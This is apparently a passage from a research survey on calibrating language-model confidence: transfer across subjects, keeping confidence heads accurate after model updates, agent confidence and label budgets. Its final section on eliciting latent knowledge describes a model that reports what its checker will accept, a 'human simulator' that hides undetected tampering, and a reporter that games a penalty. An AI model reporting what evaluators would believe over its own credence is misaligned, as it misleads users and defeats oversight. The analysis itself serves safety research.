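Training on mathematics can also improve how well a model's confidence ranks its trivia answers. After CALIBER training, the AUROC of Finlay and colleagues' larger model on TriviaQA rose from 0.60 to 0.86, while the smaller model's rose only from 0.76 to 0.81. Chandak and colleagues report that training OpenForecaster8B on news events improved its calibration on general benchmarks.

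### How much of RLCR's calibration transfers

RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 across six new question sets, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone, but the results differed greatly between sets. The table gives the ECE on each set for RLCR and for three separate estimators that judge the correctness-trained model's answers. It also includes a comparison that Damani and colleagues did not make, with a model that states a confidence of 0.62, RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, for every answer.

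| Test set | RLCR's accuracy | RLCR | Always 0.62 | Second model, logarithmic loss | Second model, Brier loss | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MATH500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
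| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Average | 56% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

RLCR's errors closely follow those of the constant. Its ECE is lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is almost the same as on HotpotQA, and highest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy is lowest and highest. The model was overconfident on SimpleQA, with an average confidence of about 0.46 if it was overconfident at every level. It was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, with an average of about 0.61 if it was underconfident at every level. Accuracy was 79 percentage points lower on SimpleQA than on CommonsenseQA, but average confidence was only about 15 points lower, so the model adjusted far too little for the harder questions.

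The ranking transferred much better. RLCR averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on the new sets, almost the same as on HotpotQA, while a constant confidence scores 0.5. This better ranking is reflected in RLCR's lower (better) Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.25 for the constant.

A model can also get a low calibration error on one dataset by luck. The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, far better than RLCR's 0.30. Damani and colleagues point out that it stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, which happened to match its accuracy of about 91% on CommonsenseQA. The same confidence range gave an ECE of 0.88 on SimpleQA.

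They also used a test that needs no answer key. If a model gives several different answers to one question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on the other sets they examined. The correctness-trained model's totals were further above 1. A developer could run this test on drug questions before anyone graded the answers. It would catch overconfidence spread over contradictory answers, but not a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

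The written analysis of possible errors helped calibration transfer to other subjects. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip it, the average ECE on the new sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the same analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement on the new sets came from the reward.

### Does a separate head transfer better?

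Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well RLCR transfers to other subjects. Damani and colleagues found that it transferred better than a linear probe or a second model, but Ni and colleagues found that it transferred much worse than their CoCal head, with an ECE of 0.354 compared with 0.104.

The choice of test questions explains part of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues' linear probe gave very low confidence on some new subjects, averaging about 0.10 on CommonsenseQA, where 91% of the answers were right. A head whose confidence drops on unfamiliar subjects looks well calibrated when the questions are hard and badly calibrated when they are easy. This probe had an ECE of 0.12 on SimpleQA and 0.81 on CommonsenseQA. All five of Ni and colleagues' factual sets were fairly hard, with accuracies from 11% to 57%. The CoCal head's average confidence was 0.35 on SQuAD, where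 accuracy was 32%, and 0.44 on WebQuestions, the easiest set, where accuracy was 57%. These results therefore don't show how the head would do on an unfamiliar subject where the model is usually right.

Damani and colleagues' two second models show that the training data does little to determine calibration in other subjects. The models were the same size and trained on the same labels, but one used the logarithmic loss and the other the Brier loss. On HotpotQA their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.07 for the logarithmic loss and 0.09 for the Brier loss. In the same order, they were 0.64 and 0.06 on SimpleQA, and 0.07 and 0.63 on GSM8K. Outside its training subject, one model tended to give high confidence and the other low, so each did well where that tendency happened to match the actual accuracy. Without SimpleQA, the model with the logarithmic loss averages an ECE of 0.16 on the other five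 sets, slightly better than RLCR's 0.18.

The gap also narrows when both studies train on mathematics. Damani and colleagues' math-trained RLCR averaged an ECE of 0.25 on five other subjects, compared with 0.27 for the better second model and 0.30 for the probe. That second model had a much lower ECE than RLCR on SimpleQA (0.11 against 0.54), but RLCR had a lower ECE on TriviaQA and GPQA, where accuracy was higher (0.10 on both, against 0.25 and 0.28).

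Ni and colleagues' version of RLCR was also unusually overconfident. On WebQuestions it got 56% right with an average confidence of 0.90, which gave an ECE of 0.35. Math-trained versions of RLCR were much better calibrated on TriviaQA, where accuracy was similar. Their ECE was 0.10 in Damani and colleagues' study, and 0.16 and 0.14 for Finlay and colleagues' two models. Ni and colleagues' run had also lost nearly ten points of accuracy in mathematics, so it is a weak basis for judging the method.

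Differences in difficulty cannot explain the ranking results, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers. RLCR's AUROC on new subjects was nearly the same in both studies, at 0.68 and 0.67. The heads' scores differed much more. Damani and colleagues' linear probe had reached only 0.55 on HotpotQA, so it had almost no ranking ability to transfer. Ni and colleagues' head, trained on new responses after RLVR ended, reached 0.67 on the factual sets with binary targets, the same as RLCR. The head trained on responses saved throughout RLVR reached 0.73.

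That last comparison is the most informative because the two heads differed mainly in which responses they learned from. With group targets, training on the saved responses also lowered the ECE on factual questions from 0.18 to 0.10, a much larger gain than in mathematics. Damani and colleagues similarly suggest that confidence in RLCR may transfer better when the model has to keep adjusting it as its accuracy improves. A mixture of responses from different stages of training may therefore matter more than whether a head or the model itself produces the number. Without any confidence training, agreement among ten sampled answers ranked the factual answers at least as well as either head, with an AUROC of 0.74, though its ECE was 0.32.

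Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared a written number with a trained probe, and the written number transferred better. The two were about equally well calibrated on TriviaQA. On MedQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.11 and 0.66 for the written number. On CommonsenseQA, the probe's ECE was 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the written number.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result for calibration but not for ranking. On SimpleQA, where both models got almost everything wrong, their critic's confidence averaged about 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the written number, so the critic was much worse calibrated. It still ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.70. Its main problem was the overall level of its confidence, as in the base-rate example, rather than a loss of useful cues.

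### Separating difficulty, format and subject

Most of these tests change several things at once. A few comparisons isolate one of them.

Ni and colleagues' mathematics tests vary in difficulty while the subject stays the same. On MATH500, their RLCR model got 86% right with an average confidence of 0.91. On the harder AIME 2025, it got 28% right and its average confidence fell to 0.33. Its ECE was slightly lower on AIME, at 0.05 compared with 0.06, so the model could recognize hard mathematics problems and adjust its confidence almost perfectly. It could not do the same for obscure facts in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, where it got 22% right with an average confidence of 0.70. The calibration therefore fails when questions are hard in a way the model did not meet in training, rather than whenever they are harder.

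Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments with QAMPARI isolate a change of format. They took the model trained to give one answer to each TriviaQA question and tested it on QAMPARI. When it had to judge a single answer, its ECE was 0.15 and its AUROC 0.72. When it had to judge each item in a list of answers, they were 0.18 and 0.66. The switch to lists did some harm, but most of the rise in ECE from 0.02 came with the new question set. Training directly on lists gave 0.11 and 0.73. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.08 and 0.69 for training on lists, so small differences here mean little.)

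The multiple-choice format alone does not explain poor transfer either. MedQA and CommonsenseQA both use it, but the same model's ECE was 0.11 on MedQA and 0.29 on CommonsenseQA. On MedQA, the error is about the size of the drop in accuracy from TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was only nine points higher than on TriviaQA, which is too little to account for an error of 0.29. At 72% accuracy, overconfidence alone can't produce an error that large, so the model must have been underconfident in at least some of its answers. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.28 before training, so training had not improved its calibration there.

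Obeso and colleagues found that transfer between formats can work in only one direction. Their probes for false names, dates and quantities worked on short answers after training on long ones, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. Long answers contain many kinds of detail, so training on them may help a probe detect a wider range of errors. The probes also succeeded on mathematics problems, which differed from the training data in both subject and format.

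A habit learned from the training format can also cause new errors. The math-trained RLCR model that Damani and colleagues had first shown examples of error analysis was 43.8% accurate on other subjects, compared with 50.9% without those examples. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. When the researchers added an instruction not to insert arbitrary numbers if a question had nothing to do with mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8%, but both confidence measures worsened. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

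### Confidence given before the answer

Confidence estimated before the model answers transfers poorly to other subjects, because it can be based only on the question. A developer might want such an estimate to decide which risky drug questions to send to a pharmacist. An estimate made after the answer can also use signs such as hesitation, contradictions or a failed check, some of which are common to many subjects.

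*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested most directly whether the confidence holds in other subjects. The method first trains a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer is right, using the model's hidden states after it has answered. It then trains a second predictor to estimate the probe's output from the hidden states before the answer. The second predictor therefore learns from a graded probability instead of a right-or-wrong label, and after training it needs only the question.

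Kale tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on nine question sets, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. On factual questions, the method lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.133 and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, compared with a probe trained directly on the correctness labels. In mathematics, AUROC rose less, from 0.63 to 0.65.

The predictors transferred to new question sets within the same group. After training on two factual sets, for example, they had a lower ECE on the third than a directly trained probe did. But they performed substantially worse when Kale moved them between groups, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

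Changes in accuracy probably account for only part of that failure. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. Accuracy could therefore fall no further than from 65% to 35%, which should lower a stated confidence of 0.80 to about 0.54. The poor transfer despite this limit suggests that the predictors relied on cues specific to each group, such as the look of a hard arithmetic problem. Outside Kale's tests, accuracy often changes much more between subjects, as it does from HotpotQA to SimpleQA.

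Two other studies support this explanation. When Ni and colleagues moved their question-only head from mathematics to factual questions, its ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.27 and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The ECE of the head that reads the whole response hardly changed. The two heads also had different training targets, so the comparison is not exact.

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.68 in mathematics but between 0.55 and 0.61 on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. On TriviaQA, the same model had a higher AUROC, 0.76, before calibration training, when it stated its confidence after answering. After training, its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.66, compared with 0.30 for CALIBER's second number.

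Outside mathematics, CALIBER's smaller model raised its initial stated confidence after reasoning by an average of about 5 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by nearly 4 when its answer was wrong. These corrections are useful, but they are too small to make up for an initial confidence that is 40 points too high.

### When almost every answer is wrong

Several of these studies use SimpleQA, on which small models get between 3% and 15% of answers right, and ECE is particularly easy to misread when accuracy is that low. If 5% of the answers are right, a model that states 0% every time has an ECE of only 0.05, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

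Damani and colleagues' second model with the Brier loss comes close to this. On SimpleQA its ECE of 0.06 was the best of any method, but its Brier score of 0.11 was no better than stating the average accuracy of 12% every time. Its AUROC was 0.60, the same as RLCR's, although RLCR's ECE was 0.34. Low confidence is still a fair warning when most answers are wrong. But on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, the second model's average confidence was only about 0.17. Its good result on SimpleQA came from a general tendency toward low confidence, which a test on hard questions alone could not have revealed.

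Two models can also have the same calibration error for different reasons. Wu and colleagues describe their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA as comparable to that of much larger commercial models. Its smoothed ECE was 0.459, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.451. Gemini got 55% of the questions right, so an error that large means it stated almost full confidence in every answer. The small model got 6% right and stated an average confidence of about 0.52. The paper also names Grok-4, but its error was clearly lower at 0.307, and GPT-5's was 0.098. The small model's AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70 after training on mathematics alone, which is stronger evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim that calibration is a transferable skill.

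Even a fairly good ranking is of limited use at such low accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are right, and software shows only the answers above a confidence threshold. If 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones pass, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, the user sees 30 right answers and 190 wrong ones. Filtering nearly triples the share of right answers, but 86% of the answers shown are still wrong.

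The Brier score gives a stricter test of transfer. If a model answers a fraction *a* of a new subject's questions correctly, stating a confidence of *a* for every answer would give a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). A transferred confidence that scores higher, and so worse, is less informative than the subject's average accuracy. RLCR beat this constant on only one of six new sets, TriviaQA, where it scored 0.20 against 0.24. On CALIBER's three sets, the smaller model beat the constant only on TriviaQA, and the larger model beat it on TriviaQA and GPQA. The standard is demanding because the constant depends on the model's accuracy in the new subject, which a developer can learn only by checking some answers there.

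## Keeping the confidence accurate when the model changes

A confidence head learns from the answers of one version of a model, and developers often keep training the model afterward. If the patient asks the same question about the antibiotic and the blood thinner after an update, the head's number may no longer match how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

### What goes stale

An update can change how accurate the model is. Suppose a developer fits a head when the model gets 60% of drug questions right, and further training raises that to 80%. If nothing else changes, the odds correction for a new subject applies here too, with a factor of 4 ÷ 1.5, or 2.67. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.60 now has an 80% chance of being right, and an answer at 0.80 has a 91% chance, so the head's stated confidence is too low. An update that improves programming but harms medical knowledge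 would make the stated confidence on medical questions too high, which is worse for the patient.

An update can also change the internal states that the head reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes trained to detect a text's authorship from a base model's states. After post-training, these probes still worked at the text's own positions but worked less well at the position where the answer forms. Confidence heads often rely on that position, and CoCal's partly does.

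How much the states change depends on the training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an early run with models that had gone through reinforcement learning alone. Their states were almost identical to the base models', and the AUROC of a base-model probe changed by at most 0.002. The paper leaves these models out of its main results because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

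A probe's ranking sometimes holds up even when the model changes a lot. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained to predict correctness from an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo3, an open model, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. But the AUROC of a probe with LoRA adapters fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

Training may also change the kind of mistakes the model makes. A head that learned to detect contradictions becomes less useful once training has removed most of the contradictory answers and left the wrong answers that are coherent.

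### One CoCal head at several stages of training

Ni and colleagues trained CoCal heads on the responses saved up to step 40, 80 or 120 of RLVR, then tested each head on the model at all three steps. When the head and the model came from different steps, AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119, about as good as when the steps matched.

This was a mild test, partly because the model's accuracy changed little. Accuracy on MATH500 was 87% at step 40 and 86% at step 120, and on AIME 2024 it rose only from 39% to 47%. In three of the six mismatched pairs, the head was also newer than the model, so its training data already included responses from that model's stage. Only the other three pairs match the situation of a developer who keeps an old head after updating the model.

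Ni and colleagues also moved these heads to models trained with DCPO and RLCR. The heads improved both ECE and AUROC for DCPO at all three stages, but for RLCR they did so reliably only at step 40. The researchers suggest that RLCR changes the model's internal states more than DCPO does, because it teaches the model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty.

### After training with a search engine

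Training a model to use tools can damage a confidence estimator much more. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted several estimators to Qwen2.5-3B and applied them to a version trained with reinforcement learning to search for evidence while reasoning. One of the estimators, HTC, comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026). The table shows AUROC on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

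| Estimator | Main input | Original model | After search training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Response of hidden states to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Intermediate and final predictions | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Intermediate and final predictions | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Statistics of the whole run | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the pre-trained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
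| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The four estimators that ranked answers best on the original model all got worse when the model changed, and CCPS fell to chance level. The two with the lowest original scores held up because they depend less on the details of how the model reasons.

To find the cause, the researchers first replaced the new model's search results with the original model's, and then kept only questions on which both models gave the same answer. The estimators still did worse than before the model changed. Next, they replaced the new model's reasoning with the original model's. This recovered 45% of the remaining loss for MICE with logistic regression, 52% for MICE with a random forest and 11% for CCPS. The changed reasoning therefore causes part of the loss. Much of the rest may come from the changed weights, which can produce different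 hidden states even for identical text.

### Adapting the estimator without new labels

Ren and colleagues found one signal that still predicted correctness after the training. An answer is more likely to be right if the model keeps giving it when it samples the final answer again. Their method, StaR-TTA, uses this signal to adjust an old estimator.

The developer first prepares the estimator on the original model, using about 1,500 labeled answers for each question set:

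1. Keep the model's reasoning fixed and sample five short final answers. Suppose four say the antibiotic is safe and one says it is not.
2. Compute three measures of stability. If the model's original answer was "safe", the share that agrees with it is 0.8. The gap between the two most common answers is 0.6. A measure of how concentrated the answers are, based on entropy, is 0.69.
3. Train a small network to score each answer from these three measures, 64 numbers derived from hidden states, and 24 statistics such as the number of searches. The training uses the right-or-wrong labels and also rewards scores that follow the ranking by stability.
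4. Fit a curve that turns the scores into probabilities.

After the update, the adaptation needs questions but no answer key:

5. Run both the original and the updated model on these questions. Average the updated model's three stability measures with a measure of how closely the two models' sampled answers agree. If three of the original model's five answers were "safe", agreement is 0.97 and the average is 0.76.
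6. Train a small linear correction to the score, so that answers with a higher average tend to rank higher. A penalty keeps the corrected scores close to the old ones.
7. Freeze the correction and use the old curve to turn the corrected scores into probabilities.

From then on, the original model is no longer needed, and the five short answers add only 0.8% to the number of tokens.

Across four question sets, the adaptation itself improved average AUROC only slightly, from 0.704 to 0.721, and slightly worsened ECE, from 0.065 to 0.069. StaR-TTA already had most of its advantage over the other estimators, whose average AUROCs were 0.65 or lower, before steps 5 to 7. Logistic regression on the three stability measures alone reached 0.680.

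Adapting on only two questions lowered average AUROC to 0.631. Adapting on 64 gave an average of 0.716, close to the result from using all the questions.

The method cannot detect a change in overall accuracy, because stability indicates which answers are more reliable but not how many are right. The curve from step 4 still reflects the original model's success rate. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, ECE was 0.009 for the original model and 0.120 for the updated one, even after adaptation. A model that confidently repeats the same mistake will also look stable.

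### Does a head need the model's own internals?

If another model can judge a model's answers as well as the model itself can, a developer can keep that judge fixed while updating the model being judged. To test whether models have an advantage in judging themselves, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would get right. Without seeing the answers, the two predicted either model's results about equally well. When they could see the answers, Qwen was the better judge of both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

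Xiao and colleagues then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models and tested it on two other models. For Phi-3-mini, it had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.876, slightly better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (0.026 and 0.853). For the larger Qwen3-32B, the two kinds of predictor performed about equally well. Neither model required new labels, although all the questions came from MMLU. The same predictor had an ECE of 0.105 on TriviaQA, so in these tests changing the subject increased calibration error more than changing the model.

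Probes on hidden states can also judge another model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models, then ran each model's answers through the other four and applied those models' probes. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for a probe on the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better, although they also had more trainable weights. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, so a fixed probe may become less reliable as the model it judges improves.

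These results suggest that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from knowing which questions are hard and from clues in the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) supports this for models that write out their answers. It found that ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did.

Models do retain some self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states after reading the question or another model's. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no clear advantage. The two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so what predicted success for one usually predicted it for the other. On the remaining questions,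 the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This fits the idea that a model's states carry some information about whether it can recall a particular fact, such as a rare drug interaction.

Question difficulty also cannot explain why one attempt at a question succeeds and another fails. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to question difficulty for predicting which answers were right across different questions, but could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

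A fixed outside judge is a reasonable choice for a developer who updates a model often, but it requires running a second model on every answer.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching, opening files or running code. An agent's confidence in the final result should usually be lower than its confidence in any one step. If a task needs ten steps to go right, and each independently has a 95% chance of going right, the agent succeeds only about 60% of the time.

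HTC, Zhang and colleagues' method in the table above, estimates the probability that the whole task succeeded. It computes 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the start and end, and how long the run is. Logistic regression combines the features into one probability. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labeled agent runs are expensive and scarce.

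One version was trained on seven question sets and tested on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks left out of training.

| Confidence on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC trained on GAIA, fewer features | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| HTC trained on the seven other sets, fewer features | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

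Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the version trained elsewhere had the lowest ECE. Its Brier score is much less impressive, since always stating 50% would score 0.25. Training on GAIA itself gave a better Brier score and a better ranking. The version trained elsewhere was much better than the last step's token probabilities, but it could not reliably identify which GAIA tasks had failed.

Predicting failure early enough to intervene is harder still. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. At the end, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the token-probability measures exceeded 0.60.

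The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, which helps explain the poor early results. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence in an abandoned search is of little use for judging the final answer. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than intervening partway.

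Those agents had no training in predicting the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used a proper scoring rule to compare the confidence at each step with the success or failure of the whole task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this lowered ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 and improved the AUROC of early steps without reducing the success rate. The tasks are very different from open-ended web research, so the two results do not conflict. Training may make early confidence useful where the outcome can be predicted early.

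### How much 100 labels can show

When an update has changed the model's overall accuracy, the developer needs new labels. Suppose pharmacists check 100 randomly chosen drug answers from the updated model. Its average confidence is 0.80, and 70 answers are right. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046

The 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%, a margin of about nine percentage points either way. The model is probably overconfident, by anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 320 labels.

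With a hundred labels, the accuracy estimate for each level of confidence is even less precise. If the developer divides the labels into ten equal groups, the estimate for a group with a true accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 28 points. These chance errors also inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on 100 answers.

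### Temperature scaling and refitting

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence with a single number, T. It takes the logarithm of the odds, divides it by T and converts the result back to a probability. At T = 2.6, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.70 and 0.80 becomes 0.63. If the model states 0.90 for every answer, finding T is equivalent to estimating the model's overall accuracy, so 100 labels again give a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

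Temperature scaling doesn't change how confidences are ranked, and no positive temperature can move a confidence across 0.5. This is a serious limit when a model is usually wrong. When Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an agent's last-step confidence, ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The ECE and Brier scores on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with an agent that succeeded about one time in ten and had a scaled confidence just above 0.5.

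Adding a constant to the log odds, as Platt scaling does, removes this limit. This means estimating two numbers instead of one, so a few hundred labels is a sensible minimum. A more flexible curve needs more labels. Xiao and colleagues fitted such a curve to their general predictor using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 labeled answers. ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.031, while AUROC stayed at 0.896.

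If the ranking itself has deteriorated, the developer has to refit the estimator. A simple estimator can learn from relatively few examples. With 100 to 400 labeled agent runs, HTC's logistic regression had lower average error than more complex methods, including two neural networks that processed the raw probabilities, and its results varied much less. Retraining on a very small sample may not help. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used 19 questions from a new test to retrain probes that predict a model's multiple-choice answer, and the probes' accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

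### Calibration within overlapping groups

All these adjustments can leave a model well calibrated on average but overconfident about, say, drug interactions and underconfident about doses. Multicalibration requires the confidence to be accurate within each of many groups, which may overlap, as questions about doses and questions about elderly patients do. A typical procedure searches for a group and a range of confidence where confidence and accuracy differ too much, shifts the confidence there, and repeats until it finds no more large gaps.

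Checking confidence within each group takes far more labels. With ten groups and five ranges of confidence, there are 50 combinations to check. If the smallest group contains a tenth of all answers, spread evenly over the five ranges, each of its combinations contains 2% of the answers. Getting 100 labels in each would take about 5,000 randomly chosen answers, and the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points where accuracy is near 70%. Even if the confidence were perfect, two or three of the 50 combinations would probably fall outside their 95% intervals by chance.

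A developer mainly worried about drug interactions can avoid most of this work by labeling only answers about them. Checking 100 of these answers in each of the five ranges takes 500 labels, but it leaves the other groups unchecked.

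## Questions that no checker can settle

Every method so far needs labels for at least some answers. But people often most want a model's confidence on questions that have no labels, such as whether a trade policy will leave a country poorer in 2060, whether a line of research deserves five more years, or whether a design too complex for any engineer to follow is safe.

Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.02 on 10,000 checked questions, but on questions that no one can check, it always states a confidence of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE on the uncheckable questions is 0.30, but nobody can calculate it, and the developer's test results would be the same if the model were perfectly calibrated on these questions. The checked questions are also not a random sample of all questions, because they include only questions that people could settle. Calibration often fails to carry over even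 from one checked subject to another, where a developer can measure the failure.

### Reporting a credence or predicting a verdict

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the model has learned, and let v be the probability that the checker will accept it. A model can earn a good score by stating p, its own credence, or by stating v, a prediction of the checker's verdict. The two numbers differ by

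v − p = P(false but accepted) − P(true but rejected)

If the checker makes no mistakes on the training questions, both terms are zero on those questions, so the two policies always state the same confidence and earn the same reward. No scoring rule can distinguish them, because a score depends only on the stated confidence and the label.

The policies produce different confidence figures when the checker's sources are wrong. Suppose doctors long considered an antibiotic safe to take with a blood thinner, and hundreds of health websites still say so. The model has also read case reports and a pharmacology paper that point to a risk of bleeding, and its credence that the combination is safe is 0.2. A retrieval checker would find the websites, so it has a 95% chance of accepting "safe". The patient sees 20% if the model reports its own credence and 95% if it predicts the checker's verdict.

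If this question were in the training set, the faulty label would favor the prediction. The developer could have specialists correct the label, which would penalize a model that predicts what the websites support. But a model that predicts the specialists' decision would still receive as much reward as an honest one, and the two would differ on the first question the specialists got wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

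*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. To predict that picture, the model must somehow represent the tampering, although the picture doesn't show it.

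The developers add an output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases that people can judge from the video. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which turns the model's own representation of events into an answer, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. On every case that people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same training loss. After tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

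Penalties designed to break the tie can fail too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary but reveal nothing about the tampering.

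Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case that defeats it. Their examples therefore show that dishonest reporting could happen, but not how often it would.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem mathematically, representing the world as a causal influence diagram. This is a network in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate nodes represent the AI's decision and its reward. In the paper's main example, an AI reads three measurements in a weather report and answers whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers never observe it, so the reward cannot depend on it directly.

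The theorem uses three definitions:

- An AI is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the conditions shift, within the range considered.
- It is honest if it gives the answer that it considers most probable.
- It is an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any robustly capable AI over another may produce the simulator.

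The proof of the second result relies on the fact that "match the truth" and "match the evaluator's best guess" have the same best policies in training. A method that can return any AI that performs perfectly in training can therefore return one that aims to match the evaluator's best guess everywhere else.

This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. A method that favors neither the honest AI nor the simulator obviously cannot guarantee the honest one. The theorem does not give a probability of failure or rule out a method that favors one of them.

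It also assumes, for simplicity, that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Real systems may be harder to question, because an advanced model might represent the world in terms that match no human concept.

The theorem covers single best guesses such as "the sun is shining", and Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside stated probabilities. The argument from a tie still applies to those, because p and v are equal wherever the checker is right. Friedl and colleagues note that random, unpredictable mistakes by the evaluator may leave an honest best guess as the best policy. Stated probabilities are more fragile here, because random mistakes change the best number to state even when they don't change the best guess.

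According to Friedl and colleagues, the theorem rules out a guarantee from any feedback-based training that "depends only on agent behaviour". A developer could avoid this limit by choosing between equally capable models using something other than their answers, such as evidence about their internal states. Training could also happen to favor honesty, since neural networks learn some of the policies that fit the data more easily than others.

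### What training tends to find

The hopeful argument is that reporting a credence is simpler than predicting the checker's verdict. A model that has already weighed the evidence about the antibiotic only needs to put the result into words, but to predict the verdict it must also work out how the checker will judge. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer questions.

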